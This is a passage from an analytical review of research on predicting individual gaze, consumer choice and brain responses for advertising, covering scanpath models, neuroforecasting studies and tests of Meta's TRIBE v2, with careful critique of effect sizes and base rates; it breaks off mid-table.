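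Chen and colleagues roughly measured the limit by scoring people's scanpaths against one another with ScanMatch, where higher scores mean closer matches. For 15 people looking at everyday photographs, human scanpaths scored 0.386, the best population model scored 0.373 and the best individual model scored 0.390. The best population model therefore predicted one person's path almost as well as another person's path did.

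A model can exceed the human score, though. In a group of 39 people, 20 of whom were autistic, human scanpaths scored 0.370 and a population model scored 0.388. This is possible because each person's path includes chance detours, so it predicts other people's paths imperfectly. The limit for an individual model is how consistently the same person would look at the same picture twice. That is hard to measure because the person may remember the picture the second time.

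A model can accurately predict how long people look at an ad without predicting how long any one person will look. In *Ad gazer*, Ye, Wedel and Pieters (2025) trained a model called AdGazer on eye-tracking data for 3,531 digital display ads and the pages around them. For ads not used in training, its predictions of how long people looked at each ad had a correlation of 0.83 with the actual times, which means they accounted for about 69% (0.83 squared) of the variation between ads. For the brand within the ad, the correlation was 0.80.

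However, the actual times were aggregated across viewers. If one person looked at an ad for half a second and another for three and a half seconds, AdGazer could predict the two-second average exactly and still be wrong by a second and a half for each of them. The 0.83 measures how well the model distinguishes between ads, not how well anyone could predict differences between viewers.

Maryland Smith Research (2026) presents AdGazer, which includes a procedure for matching ads to pages, as a tool for placing ads more effectively. Features of the surrounding page contributed at least a third of the predicted time on an ad. If those predictions hold when someone moves an ad to a new page, an advertiser could win more attention by choosing pages well, without using personal data.

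### Fitting a model to one person

To build an individual model, developers record some of a person's scanpaths, encode her habits as a set of numbers, and give the model those numbers with a new picture so that it can predict her scanpath on that picture. Chen and colleagues' method, individualized scanpath prediction (ISP), was one of the first to work this way. It starts with an arbitrary identifier for each viewer and learns a set of numbers for each one. The model uses these numbers early on to mark regions of the picture that the viewer is likely to prefer, and again at the end to weight four candidate maps for the next fixation. Someone absent from the training data has no numbers, so the developers would have to train the model further to include her.

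EyeFormer, from the same year, makes it easier to add a new person. Jiang and colleagues used recordings of 62 people looking at posters, web pages and other screens for up to seven seconds each. They trained the model on 53 of these people. For each of the other nine, they adjusted the part of the model that encodes the viewer, using 50 scanpaths, or less than six minutes of viewing.

Xue, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot Personalized Scanpath Prediction*, tried to further reduce the data needed from each person. In a presentation of the work, they say that collecting data for scanpath models can take up to 12 hours per person, which is impractical for advertising or recommendations. Their method uses a new person's scanpaths from at most ten pictures. A separate network learns to give similar encodings to scanpaths from the same person and different encodings to scanpaths from different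 people. It can then encode a new person's scanpaths without further training. If this works outside the laboratory, an app with a good eye tracker could collect enough data while a new user looked through a few welcome screens.

The FixATE method from *Through Their Eyes* predicts clicks as well as gaze. Its developers used 575 sessions in which 83 people chose a film from a grid of 15 posters. They left an ordinary vision-language model unchanged and added a learned sequence of inputs before its instructions. Each user's sequence is a weighted blend of eight patterns shared by all users, so only eight weights are specific to each person.

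The table gives the main results for three of these methods. The ISP test compares the path predicted for one viewer with all 15 viewers' real paths on the same picture, and counts how often that viewer's own real path is the most similar.

| Method | People | Data from each person | Measure | Without personal model | With personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISP | 15 | Several hundred pictures | Right viewer ranked first (chance 6.7%) | 7.0% | 12.7% |
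| EyeFormer | 9 new viewers | 50 scanpaths | Distance from the real path (lower is better) | 4.069 | 4.058 |
| FixATE | 83 | About 6 sessions | Correct film out of 15 (chance 6.7%) | 10.5% untuned, 9.2% with the same weights for everyone | 21.1% |

ISP's predicted paths matched the right viewer better than chance would, but 87% of the time they matched some other viewer's path best. ISP did much better at predicting general habits. Chen and colleagues ranked the 39 people in their other group by the share of fixations that landed on people in the pictures. ISP's predicted rankings correlated with the real one at 0.62 and 0.69, depending on the underlying model, compared with −0.14 to 0.18 for population models.

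How much personalisation appears to help EyeFormer depends heavily on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared each viewer's own model with models fitted to other viewers, which had an average error of 4.152, and found that personalisation reduced the error by about 2%. Their population model had an error of 4.069, and the reduction against it is only about 0.3%. On MultiMatch, another similarity score, the population model did slightly better than the personalised ones, at 0.841 against 0.834. The comparisons with the population model are approximate, because it may not have been tested on exactly the same viewers as the individual models. They suggest that, relative to the population model, using another viewer's model increases the error more than using the viewer's own model reduces it.

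FixATE's result is the most impressive of the three because accuracy doubled, from 8 correct predictions to 16, but it is fragile because the test contained only 76 clicks. Even the best version predicted the wrong film nearly four times out of five. With a different vision-language model, correct predictions rose from 9 to 13. Giving every user the same weights made both models worse than leaving them untuned, which suggests that this was a poor population model. A better one might have closed some of the gap.

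### Written descriptions in place of gaze data

Recording gaze requires a camera, while many advertisers already hold descriptions of people's interests. If a model could accurately forecast someone's gaze from such a description, these advertisers would not need eye tracking. Shin (2026), in *Persona Lenses*, tested how strongly a written persona affects simulated gaze. Shin gave vision-language models a screenshot of a web page and a profile of a fictional person, and asked them to list where that person would look and for how long. Each profile had two versions that differed in one interest; for example, one might be passionate about sports and the other averse to them. Shin compared the share of viewing time that the models assigned to the page's sports section for each version.

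The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, separated the two versions by 7.6 percentage points, while one with 32 billion parameters separated them by 29.6. Shin also had the small model first write a note about what the person would look at, which added about 29 points.

A larger effect is not necessarily more accurate. With the note, the models also changed their forecasts when Shin altered details that should not affect gaze on these pages, such as the person's sleep schedule or a fondness for knitting, and the scanpaths were somewhat less like those of real viewers. Shin also tried training the small model to produce paths that went toward topics the persona liked and away from topics it disliked. In the most extreme versions, between 56% and 89% of the simulated paths for people averse to a topic never touched its section, compared with 14% before training. Someone who dislikes sports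 would presumably still glance at a sports headline now and then. Shin reduced the problem by limiting how lopsided a path could be.

About 70% of the large model's effect disappeared when Shin removed the topic names from the pages, so the model seems to have relied heavily on matching words in the profile to words on the screen. More importantly, Shin did not compare the forecasts with the gaze of people who really have these interests, because no public gaze dataset labels its viewers by interest. There is therefore no evidence yet that a written persona can replace gaze data. A direct test would record the gaze of sports fans and people who dislike sports on the same pages, and check whether the persona improves on a population model's forecasts for each group.

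### What gaze reveals about a person

A seller may gain more from using gaze to predict what a person will do than from predicting the gaze itself. In more than 90% of cases in the film sessions from *Through Their Eyes*, the user clicked one of the two films she had looked at longest. But the viewing times cover the whole session, including the moments just before the click. People usually look at what they are about to click, so the figure partly reflects decisions users had already made.

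A better test uses only the beginning of the session. Moshe Unger, Michel Wedel and Alexander Tuzhilin developed RETINA, a neural network that predicts which of several products a person will choose. *Predicting consumer choice from raw eye-movement data* explains that RETINA takes the full recording from both eyes without first reducing it to fixations, a step that could lose information. Jungpil Hahn, summarising a talk on the work, notes that the network received gaze coordinates but no description of what was at them. *STARE* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, reports that RETINA predicted choices among four options on a website better than several statistical methods did.

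The technology site TechPlugged reports that when people were choosing among four laptops, RETINA predicted their choice correctly more than 70% of the time after five seconds of eye movements. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time if the laptops were equally popular. Accuracy above 70% would be high enough to interest a seller. It is less clear whether the network detects a preference before the shopper is aware of it or only once she has nearly decided. Asking shoppers at several points which laptop they favor would help to separate these possibilities.

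Smart glasses could also estimate how hard their wearer is thinking. For *GazeMind* (2026), researchers at Meta, Northwestern University and the eye-tracking company HarmonEyes recorded 152 people who wore research glasses while they solved reading problems, played a card game and did a memory task. Every 15 to 30 seconds, the participants rated their mental load aloud. A language model then used five seconds of gaze data, including blinks and pupil size, to classify the load as low, moderate or high. It was right 62.7% of the time on 46 people whose data the researchers had not used to build the system. Other methods were right 33 to 40% of the time, hardly better than guessing among three levels.

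Only part of this accuracy came from knowledge of the individual. The system used the memory task to assign each new wearer to one of three types, such as people who blink a lot and have restless eyes, which raised accuracy from 45.3% to 49.1%. Accuracy rose more, to 62.7%, when the researchers gave the language model three similar examples from other people of the same type doing the same task.

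The researchers want glasses to hold back notifications when the wearer is busy. The hypothetical shopping app could use the same estimate of mental load to time its warranty offers. An error rate of 37% would be a serious problem for a doctor but perhaps not for the app. If the three levels were equally common and the errors evenly spread, about 63% of the moments labelled as high load would actually be high load, compared with 33% of moments chosen at random. However, the system relied on rules the researchers had derived separately for each task. Short fixations can mean low load in reading and high load in a fast game, so the app's developers would need labelled recordings of people shopping.

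How accurately a program can identify a person from their gaze depends on how much gaze data it has and how many people it must choose among. ISP's 87% error rate came from matching a single gaze path to one of 15 viewers. Kollenda and colleagues had a 22% error rate, but they chose between two people and used gaze data from 50 scenes.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether gaze could reveal a medical condition. They trained a small network to classify people as autistic or not from the numbers ISP had learned for each of the 39 people in their mixed group, always testing it on a person left out of the network's training. It classified 32 of the 39 correctly (82.1%), or 28 (71.8%) with a different underlying model. ISP had learned the numbers without any information about diagnoses, so a company that stored similar numbers to predict gaze could unintentionally hold medical information about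 its users.

Chen and colleagues describe this accuracy as similar to clinical gold standards, but about half the people in their sample were autistic, and a positive result would be much less reliable in a group where autism is rarer. Suppose a company applied the same test to 1,000 users, of whom 20 were autistic, and it was right for 82% of the autistic users and 82% of the others. It would flag about 16 autistic users and about 176 others, so more than nine in ten of the people it flagged would not be autistic.

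## What brain and body measurements predict in neuromarketing studies

Eye tracking shows what a shopper looked at, but not whether she wanted it. Companies can ask her, but people often say they would buy a product and then do not buy it. Neuromarketing researchers therefore measure brain activity and bodily responses while people look at products or advertisements. If these measurements reveal desires that shoppers do not report, sellers might use them to predict, and perhaps influence, what shoppers buy.

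### What the instruments record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through the oxygen in the blood. When part of the brain becomes more active, blood vessels send it more oxygen-rich blood, which changes the magnetic signal the scanner detects. The scanner can locate this change to within a few millimetres, even deep in the brain, but the blood takes several seconds to respond. Neuromarketing researchers pay most attention to the ventral striatum, a deep region that becomes more active when people anticipate a reward, and especially to its nucleus accumbens.

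EEG, which uses electrodes on the scalp, can follow changes within milliseconds. It mainly picks up activity near the brain's surface, so it cannot measure the nucleus accumbens directly. One popular EEG measure compares activity on the left and right sides of the front of the brain. Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues (2015) note that some researchers treat it as a sign of pleasant feelings, while others think it shows an urge to approach something, whether or not the feeling is pleasant.

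Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so skin conductance rises shortly after a viewer becomes aroused. But an ad that delights her could produce the same reading as one that infuriates her. The pulse and pupil data that Wei and colleagues gave their chatbot have a similar limitation. Eye tracking adds which parts of the ad she looked at and for how long.

Venkatraman and colleagues compared these methods on a set of 30-second television ads. They estimated how strongly sales responded to each ad, then checked which measurements helped explain the differences. fMRI explained the most beyond what ordinary survey questions did, and activity in the ventral striatum was the strongest predictor. Six companies supplied the ads and sales data and helped pay for the study. In Duke Fuqua's *Brain Scans Help Predict Ad Success*, Bryan Bollinger, one of the researchers, calls the evidence preliminary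 and says there may have been too little data to show what the other methods can do.

### Forecasting a market from a few brains

Neuroforecasting uses brain activity measured in a small group to forecast the behaviour of a much larger one. Volunteers look at items, such as products, and decide which ones they want, usually knowing that one of their decisions will be carried out. The researchers average the volunteers' brain responses to each item. They then test whether the items with stronger responses do better in a separate market, and whether the volunteers' own choices would have forecast this just as well. Averaging leaves one value per item, so the number of items limits the precision of the forecast, however many people the researchers scan.

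In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned the brains of 30 people as they considered 36 documentary films seeking money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. Each volunteer had $5 and could lose it by agreeing to fund a film. Weeks later, 18 of the films had reached their funding targets. A model that used the volunteers' choices and ratings classified 52.9% of the films correctly, little better than guessing. A model that used activity in a few preselected brain regions classified 59.1% correctly, and one that used activity across the whole brain classified 67% correctly. Of the preselected regions, only the nucleus accumbens helped forecast which films would succeed.

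Brain data were much less useful for predicting what a particular volunteer would do. The volunteers' ratings predicted their individual decisions with 86.4% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for activity in the brain regions, and combining the two gave 85.7%. Volunteers gave the ratings after deciding, so they may have adjusted them to match their decisions. Still, a seller predicting whether one of these people would fund a film would probably have done better to ask how much they liked it than to use their brain data.

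The market forecasts also look less impressive beside simple alternatives. On Kickstarter, 83% of the films advertised with a picture of a face reached their funding targets, compared with 50% of those that showed text and 17% of those that showed a place. A rule based only on the type of picture would have classified 26 of the 36 films (72%) correctly, although nobody could have known the rule in advance. However, Genevsky and colleagues found that activity in the nucleus accumbens remained a significant predictor after they controlled for the type of picture.

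The researchers repeated the study with 32 people and another 36 projects, and activity in the nucleus accumbens again helped to forecast success. A model using brain activity classified 61.1% of outcomes correctly, compared with 55.8% for one using choices and ratings. But only 14 of these projects succeeded, so predicting failure every time would also have been correct 61.1% of the time. The researchers compared their result with a chance level of 50%, which is appropriate only if they tested the model on equal numbers of successes and failures. They describe balancing the data in this way for individual decisions but not for market outcomes.

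Veillette, Heald and colleagues (2023), in *Single-trial visually evoked potentials predict both individual choice and market outcomes*, tried the same task with EEG. They analysed recordings from 16 people who considered 91 Kickstarter projects, including the original 36. Their score is the probability that a model will rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 50%. EEG scored 55.2% at its best, 230 milliseconds after the project's picture appeared, while the volunteers' own choices scored 50%. EEG predicted individual choices with a score of up to 58.4%. The researchers corrected their significance tests for the many moments they had tested, but picking the best moment probably still inflates both scores somewhat.

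Other researchers have used sales as the outcome. In *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*, Kislov, Shestakova and colleagues (2023) scanned 22 customers of a restaurant chain while they looked at 78 dishes from a new menu, then obtained a year of sales figures from the chain. Activity in one part of the ventral striatum had a correlation of 0.28 with sales, accounting for about 8% of the variation in sales between dishes. A model using the type of dish, its price and weight, and the participants' choices and survey answers accounted for 28%, and adding brain activity raised this to 33%. The researchers fitted these models to all 78 dishes, so the percentages show how well the models describe known sales. Forecasts for another menu would probably be less accurate.

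Albuquerque, Tusche and colleagues (2026) ran the most commercially realistic test, in *Do fMRI Data Improve Predictions of Product Adoption by Store Managers*. They studied 56 food and drink products at a German retail chain with nearly 7,000 stores, using scans of 44 people and a survey of 1,451 customers. Dolan (2026) reports in *Can brain scans help retailers predict grocery sales?* that the survey was best at forecasting which products store managers would stock. Adding it to market data such as prices and promotions reduced errors by 11.3%. The scans were best at forecasting how much each store would then sell, improving accuracy by 18% over market data. That figure doesn't measure how much better the scans were than the survey.

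Scans helped most with products that consumers considered innovative. INSEAD Knowledge's *When Brain Scans Beat Surveys (and When They Don't)* suggests that people struggle to predict their own behaviour towards something they have never tried. It estimates that scanning people for 50 products costs about €30,000, twice as much as a survey, and could save the chain about €56,000 a year, or about €8 per store. The savings would come from stocking products in better quantities, which doesn't require persuading anyone to buy anything.

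### Shared reactions and personal ones

Brian Knutson and Alexander Genevsky propose "partial scaling" to explain how people's brain activity could forecast a market when their choices cannot, even though the brain activity helps to produce those choices. They suggest that only some parts of a decision generalise from individuals to crowds. On their account, a person first has a quick emotional response and then weighs it against her own circumstances. Veillette and colleagues give the example of someone who admires a sports car and then remembers that she already has a car. Many people would share her admiration, but they differ in whether they need a car.

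Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, express the idea as an equation:

*U*ᵢₒ = *V*ₐₒ + *V*ᵢₒ.

Here *U*ᵢₒ is the value of option *o* to person *i*, *V*ₐₒ is the part of that value that people share, and *V*ᵢₒ is the part particular to that person. When researchers average the choices of a large and varied group, the personal parts mostly cancel out. With 30 students they may not, because the group is small and because students may share tastes that other people lack. Scanning more students would solve only the first problem. If activity in the nucleus accumbens mainly reflects *V*ₐₒ, measuring it avoids both problems.

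To test this, the researchers took existing brain scans of 32 people considering crowdfunding projects and 33 people watching online videos. They then asked 2,956 people online to choose among the same projects and 992 to say which of the same videos they would keep watching. They divided each online group into quarters by how closely its members resembled the scanned volunteers in age, education, employment and other characteristics. For crowdfunding, the volunteers' choices were a statistically significant predictor of choices in the most similar quarter but not in the least similar. Activity in the nucleus accumbens predicted choices in both quarters about equally well. For videos, the volunteers' choices predicted those of neither quarter, while activity in the nucleus accumbens again predicted both.

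The volunteers' brain activity was also more alike in the nucleus accumbens than in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that researchers associate with weighing considerations, as the partial scaling account would predict. However, the online "markets" in this study were surveys, and the preferences people expressed in them correlated at only 0.12 and 0.24 with what happened on the real websites. Asking volunteers who resembled the online participants was also nearly as good as scanning volunteers who didn't. Among the online participants most like the volunteers, the volunteers' crowdfunding choices accounted for 19% of the variation between projects, compared with 21% for a model based on brain activity.

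Other findings complicate this account. The EEG signal that forecast Kickstarter outcomes appeared within a quarter of a second, while people were still processing the picture. Veillette and colleagues therefore suggest that early processing of any kind, including perception and attention, may generalise, and that emotional responses forecast markets because they are fast. But they cannot rule out that their signal was connected to activity in the nucleus accumbens. Genevsky and colleagues also cite earlier research in which activity in the medial prefrontal cortex forecast how many people would call in response to health advertisements, although activity there should predict group behaviour poorly if it mainly reflects personal considerations.

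The grocery study also casts some doubt on the idea that survey answers contain a lot of personal taste. If they did, a survey of 1,451 representative customers should forecast better than a survey of 44 volunteers, but the researchers gave both groups the same questions and found no difference. The most useful question for forecasting what managers would stock was whether other people would buy the product. Perhaps this question leads people to set their own tastes aside, so that a questionnaire can also measure the shared part of value. But the volunteers in the crowdfunding study could not tell which films would succeed, so asking people to predict what others will do does not always work.

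If the partial scaling account is right, neuroforecasting works because it leaves out much of what makes one customer different from another. A seller trying to steer a particular shopper would need to know *V*ᵢₒ, and the best-supported brain measure contains little information about it. In the restaurant study, for instance, activity in the ventral striatum did not correlate significantly with how often the volunteers chose a dish themselves, while survey answers accounted for 69% of the variation. Evidence that brain data can forecast a crowd's choices therefore does not show that anyone can use such data to steer an individual.

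However, influencing a crowd might be enough for a seller. An advertiser could scan the brains of 30 paid volunteers, choose the ad that produced the strongest response and show it to millions of people whose brains nobody had measured. This could be manipulation under Susser and colleagues' hidden-influence account if the advertiser concealed how the ad was meant to work, but the ad would not be tailored to individual viewers.

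### From brain activity to feelings

The emotional explanation for these forecasts relies on reverse inference, which means working backwards from activity in a brain region to what a person is thinking or feeling. Cao and Reimann (2020), in *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience*, analyse the problem using Bayes' theorem:

*P*(feeling | activity) = *P*(activity | feeling) × *P*(feeling) / *P*(activity).

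Suppose a shopper wants 30 of the 100 products she sees. A region of her brain becomes active for 80% of the products she wants and 40% of those she doesn't, perhaps because it also responds to surprise. It will then be active for 24 products she wants and 28 she doesn't. A researcher who took this activity as a sign of desire would be wrong about 28 of those 52 products, even though the region is twice as likely to become active for a product she wants.

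Many brain regions have several functions. The anterior cingulate cortex, for example, responds to conflicting information and to gaining and losing rewards. Consumer researchers have interpreted activity in the insula as evidence of negative feelings, social influence and a desire for rewards. Cao and Reimann recommend designing tasks that rule out alternative explanations, examining patterns of activity across many small areas, and checking interpretations against people's ratings and behaviour. Researchers can also use Neurosynth, a database of more than 14,000 brain-imaging papers, to see how specifically a region's activity indicates a particular mental process.

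A brain signal can forecast sales even if nobody knows what mental state it reflects, so a grocery chain could use one to decide how much soup to order. An advertiser who wanted to exploit a shopper's anxiety would need to know that the signal reflected anxiety. If it reflected curiosity instead, an ad designed to play on her fears might have no effect or put her off.

### Small samples and flexible methods

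The crowdfunding model that used whole-brain data classified 24 of 36 films correctly. With so few films, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. In the 2025 study, Genevsky and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller groups from their own volunteers and found that 20 to 25 people were enough for a significant forecast. Defenders of the method argue from this that scanning more people may not be necessary. But the analysis reused data in which the effect was already present and left the number of projects and videos unchanged, so it cannot show that 25 new volunteers would produce a good forecast for a new set of products.

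Researchers must also choose which part of the brain to examine, at what moment and with which statistical model, and if they try several options, one may succeed by luck. Rachel Kennedy and Haydn Northover, whose advice to advertisers WARC summarises, warn that "different software can give different answers". Kislov and colleagues openly report three ways of locating the relevant part of the ventral striatum. Activity in the area they chose using their own volunteers' food preferences was significantly correlated with sales. For two areas taken from earlier research, the correlations were weaker (0.20 and 0.15) and not significant. Kislov and colleagues suggest that food may activate a slightly different area from other rewards. This is plausible, and they did not use the sales figures to choose the area, but the result needs confirmation with another menu.

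Reviews of the wider field find similar inconsistency. *A systematic review of the prediction of consumer preference using EEG measures* (Byrne, Bonfiglio and colleagues, 2022) covers 174 papers. One of the two EEG measures the reviewers considered most reliable compares activity on the left and right sides of the front of the brain, but even those two measures gave mixed results when researchers related them to preferences and purchases. The reviewers are more optimistic about machine learning, especially when it combines EEG with eye tracking or facial expressions.

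Pamfili, Karakoç and Ülker (2026), in *Neurophysiological Correlates of Consumer Responses*, combined 22 studies that used EEG, eye tracking, skin conductance or several methods together. In the studies that reported correlations, the average correlation between these measurements and consumers' responses was about 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.61. The measurements could therefore account for between less than 1% and about 37% of the variation in responses. Chance did not explain most of the variation between the studies' results, and neither did any of the study characteristics that the researchers tested.

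Pamfili and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often, among the studies that compared averages, but the effect remained significant after they corrected for it. Their analysis provides little evidence about neuroforecasting because it did not include fMRI. It also covered only preferences, attitudes, evaluations of ads and intentions to buy, and a measurement that predicts what people say they will buy might not predict sales.

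Commercial ties are another concern. In *Multiple "buy buttons" in the brain*, researchers scanned people's brains as they looked at six chocolate advertisements, then ranked the ads by brain response to forecast supermarket sales. *The Psychologist* criticised the paper for not disclosing that one of its authors worked for Ferrero, the chocolate manufacturer. The result could still be correct, but the undisclosed tie and the small number of ads give readers more reason to want an independent replication.

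### Measurements that companies sell

An advertiser who hires a neuromarketing company may get less information about the method than a reader of a scientific paper does. In 2011 the Advertising Research Foundation (ARF), an industry body, published the results of Neuro 1, a trial in which eight companies took part. ARF's report described the companies as "truly onto something". Varan, Lang and colleagues analysed the results in *How reliable are neuromarketers' measures of advertising effectiveness* (2015) and concluded that the companies' methods revealed "no common truth" about the ads.

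Companies may have disagreed because they measured different things, such as attention and pleasure. An ad can attract attention without being pleasant. They may also have measured the same thing badly, but outsiders could not tell which because many of the methods were proprietary. Varan and colleagues also object that companies have encouraged advertisers to think biological measurements are more reliable than surveys simply because they are biological. Some of these critics owned neuromarketing companies themselves, so they were not hostile to neuromarketing as a whole.

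In its response, ARF agrees that the industry needs more transparency and validation, and advises advertisers to compare companies carefully. It adds that Varan and colleagues wrote their paper in 2013 and 2014, and that the field may have changed since. In the foundation's next project, Neuro 2, Venkatraman and colleagues compared television ads using publicly available methods. This makes their findings easier to check but does not validate the private scores that companies sell.

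Academic researchers have been more open. Veillette and colleagues, and Genevsky and colleagues in their 2025 paper, put their data online, so other people can test whether the results depend on particular analytical choices. Nobody outside a company can test its secret formula this way, but an advertiser could ask the company to score old ads without seeing their sales figures, then compare the scores with the sales.

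### Using the measurements to change behaviour

None of these researchers used brain data to change what people bought or funded. Venkatraman and colleagues came closer than most because they studied how strongly sales responded to advertising, while most neuroforecasting studies predict how popular something will be. The chocolate study also compared ads that a shop could choose between. To test whether brain data make advertising more influential, researchers would have to randomly assign shops to show either an ad chosen using scans or one chosen using a survey, then compare sales.

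Genevsky and colleagues suggest that their findings could point to "levers for intervention". Their example is that a positive face in a request for a small loan can increase activity in the nucleus accumbens, and that requests with such faces are more likely to receive funding. The crowdfunding study is a reason for caution, because films advertised with faces did very well on Kickstarter but not clearly better than others in the scanner. Volunteers there agreed to fund 40% of films advertised with faces, 44% of those advertised with places and 32% of those advertised with text, and these differences were not statistically significant. Film-makers choose their own pictures, so the ones who chose faces may have had better projects or more friends.

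To test whether brain data help to steer individuals, researchers would have to compare ads chosen using each person's own scans with ads chosen using other people's. Even if people's own scans made the ads more effective, few shoppers would agree to be scanned for advertising. So to use brain responses on a large scale, a company would need software that could predict them from the ad alone.

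## Tests of software that predicts brain responses

Brain-encoding models estimate the brain activity that an ad or other material will evoke, without scanning anyone. Meta released one, TRIBE v2, in March 2026, and marketers soon became interested. Researchers have since tested whether its output predicts any viewer behavior.

### How TRIBE v2 works

*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, which uses three existing AI models, one for video, one for sound and one for a transcript of the speech. The researchers did not train these models further. Twice a second, each model turns its input into a long list of numbers. The video model works from the last four seconds of footage, and the language model from the last 1,024 words. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind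 chatbots, to combine these lists over windows of 100 seconds and reproduce real brain scans. For each second of video, the transformer outputs a predicted fMRI signal at 20,484 points on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

During training, the network had a separate final layer for each volunteer, so it could learn from several people at once. A tenth of the time, the researchers bypassed these layers and used a shared one for an "unseen subject". The shared layer lets the software predict a typical response to a new video without information about the viewer.

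Meta trained TRIBE v2 on 452 hours of fMRI recordings from 25 people. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images* mistakenly reports that Meta trained it on all of the project's recordings, which total more than 1,000 hours and come from 720 people. D'Ascoli and colleagues kept the recordings from the other 695 people for testing. They also simulated some classic experiments by giving the software pictures of faces, places, bodies and written words. It predicted activity in the regions that respond to each of these in real brains.

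### Predicting an average brain

TRIBE v2 did best on recordings of 176 people who had watched films in an unusually powerful scanner. Its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average activity, about twice that of a typical volunteer's own scan with the same average. The software can match the group better than most of its members do because a single scan contains much more than the response people share. Scans include distortions from heartbeats, head movements and the scanner itself, according to The Decoder, and people's brains also respond somewhat differently.

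For example, suppose that the shared response at one point on the cortex has a variance of 1, and that personal differences and noise add a variance of 24 to each scan. One person's scan will then have a correlation of 1/√25, or 0.2, with the shared response. Software with a correlation of 0.4 with the shared response accounts for only 16% of its variation, but is still a better guide to it than one scan. If the software has no information about personal differences, its correlation with one person's scan will be 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. Some of that shortfall is due to scanner noise, so the software may predict the person's real response somewhat better than this suggests, but it still can't predict how that response differs from everyone else's.

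TRIBE v2, as released, is a population model. The documentation in Meta's *TRIBE v2* states that its predictions are for the "average" subject. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, found that its predictions for four different volunteers were identical, because the released version contains no settings for individuals. The model does not represent a particular person, although Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls it a "digital twin of human neural activity". Because the software receives only the ad, it would make the same prediction for two shoppers watching that ad, or for one shopper who watched it in the morning and again when she was exhausted.

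D'Ascoli and colleagues also fitted TRIBE v2 to individuals, using half of each person's scans, up to an hour. This significantly improved its predictions in every dataset. The fitted models were two to four times as accurate as a simpler model trained only on that person's scans. This comparison does not measure the gain from individual modelling, because the fitted models had also learned from other people's scans. The researchers plot the gain over the unfitted model but do not give a number.

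A company that wanted to personalise TRIBE v2 in this way would have to scan each customer with MRI. Simulated data might shorten the scan. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) studied the reverse problem of identifying which picture someone saw from her brain activity. When real scans were scarce, adding simulated ones made the right picture up to 68% more likely to appear among the top ten candidates. The paper's preferred explanation is that the simulated scans supplied more varied pictures and information about how people in general respond. The system still needed real scans to learn anything about the particular person.

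### A test against YouTube replays

Even without individual predictions, a company might use TRIBE v2 to make videos that hold a crowd's attention. Sahu and Pandey tested this idea in July 2026 on 48 YouTube videos, ranging from music to science. They compared the model's predictions for the first minute of each video with YouTube's graph of the moments viewers replay most. They describe the model as the winner of a 2025 brain-prediction competition, which was an earlier version of TRIBE, but the file they name is the released TRIBE v2.

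They reduced the predicted activity in each second to a single number:

*e*ₜ = √((1/*V*) Σ *P*ₜᵥ²).

Here *P*ₜᵥ is the predicted activity at point *v* in second *t*, and *V* is the number of points. The result is large when predicted activity is far above or below zero at many points.

Comparing this number directly with the replay graph could be misleading, because viewers often replay the opening of a video whatever it contains, and predicted activity often declines as a clip goes on. The researchers therefore fitted a smooth curve over time to each series, subtracted it and correlated what remained. The average correlation was 0.058, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The loudness of the soundtrack gave a similar correlation, 0.040. Looking only at particular parts of the cortex never raised the correlation above 0.09. The replay graphs were consistent enough for a perfect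 predictor to score about 0.9, so noise in them does not explain the low correlations.

A more elaborate analysis did much better, but no better than a forecast that ignored the brain predictions. The researchers trained a statistical model to turn predicted brain activity into a replay graph, testing it each time on a video left out of its training. The model achieved a correlation of 0.47, the same as they got by using the average replay pattern of the other videos as the forecast.

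This happened because replay graphs tend to have similar shapes. The researchers had subtracted a quadratic curve, which can bend only once, so part of the common shape remained for the statistical model to learn. When they subtracted a more flexible curve, the correlation fell to 0.14. The forecasts then matched the graphs of other videos just as well (0.15) as those of the videos they were meant for. A company that skipped these checks could unknowingly sell a brain-based forecast that contained no information about the customer's video.

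The test makes a correlation above about 0.14 unlikely, but 48 videos are too few to rule out a smaller one, such as 0.1. All the videos were also popular, with between 80,000 and 9 billion views, because the researchers needed videos with replay graphs. This especially limits another of their comparisons, in which videos with stronger predicted activity did not have more views. A sample that included unpopular videos might give a different result.

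The released model covers only the brain's surface, so its predictions also leave out the nucleus accumbens, whose measured activity helped forecast crowdfunding success. D'Ascoli and colleagues did predict activity in eight deeper regions for their paper, but the correlations there were two to three times lower than on the cortex.

Sahu and Pandey propose that training on a group smooths away what is distinctive about particular people and videos. Losing differences between people seems unlikely to explain this failure, because a replay graph combines data from many viewers. The evidence that differences between videos were lost is also weak. The video model's own output matched the right replay graph slightly better than the wrong ones (0.12 against 0.05), but this difference could be due to chance.

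The researchers also fitted separate models to four people's scans and checked whether viewers replayed the moments when the four simulated brains responded most alike. Earlier research had linked similar responses in real brains to audiences' preferences, but the correlation between similarity in the simulated responses and replays was −0.04. The missing reward regions may explain the failure at least as well as averaging does. People may also replay a moment for reasons largely unrelated to excitement, such as not catching what someone said.

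### Predicting which videos people remember

An advertiser might care more about whether people remember a video than whether they replay it. *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior* (Rodrigues, 2026) tested whether TRIBE v2's predictions of brain activity can help forecast memory. TRIBE v2 calculates these predictions from the video, so they could forecast memory without adding anything to the information the video model had already extracted. Rodrigues therefore compared the predicted brain activity with the video model's own output.

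The test used 499 clips from the Memento10k collection and 820 from the VideoMem collection. Both come with scores for how likely people are to recognise each clip later. The table gives the rank correlation between forecast and actual scores. Where training and testing used the same collection, the test clips were left out of training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Predicted brain activity | Video model alone |
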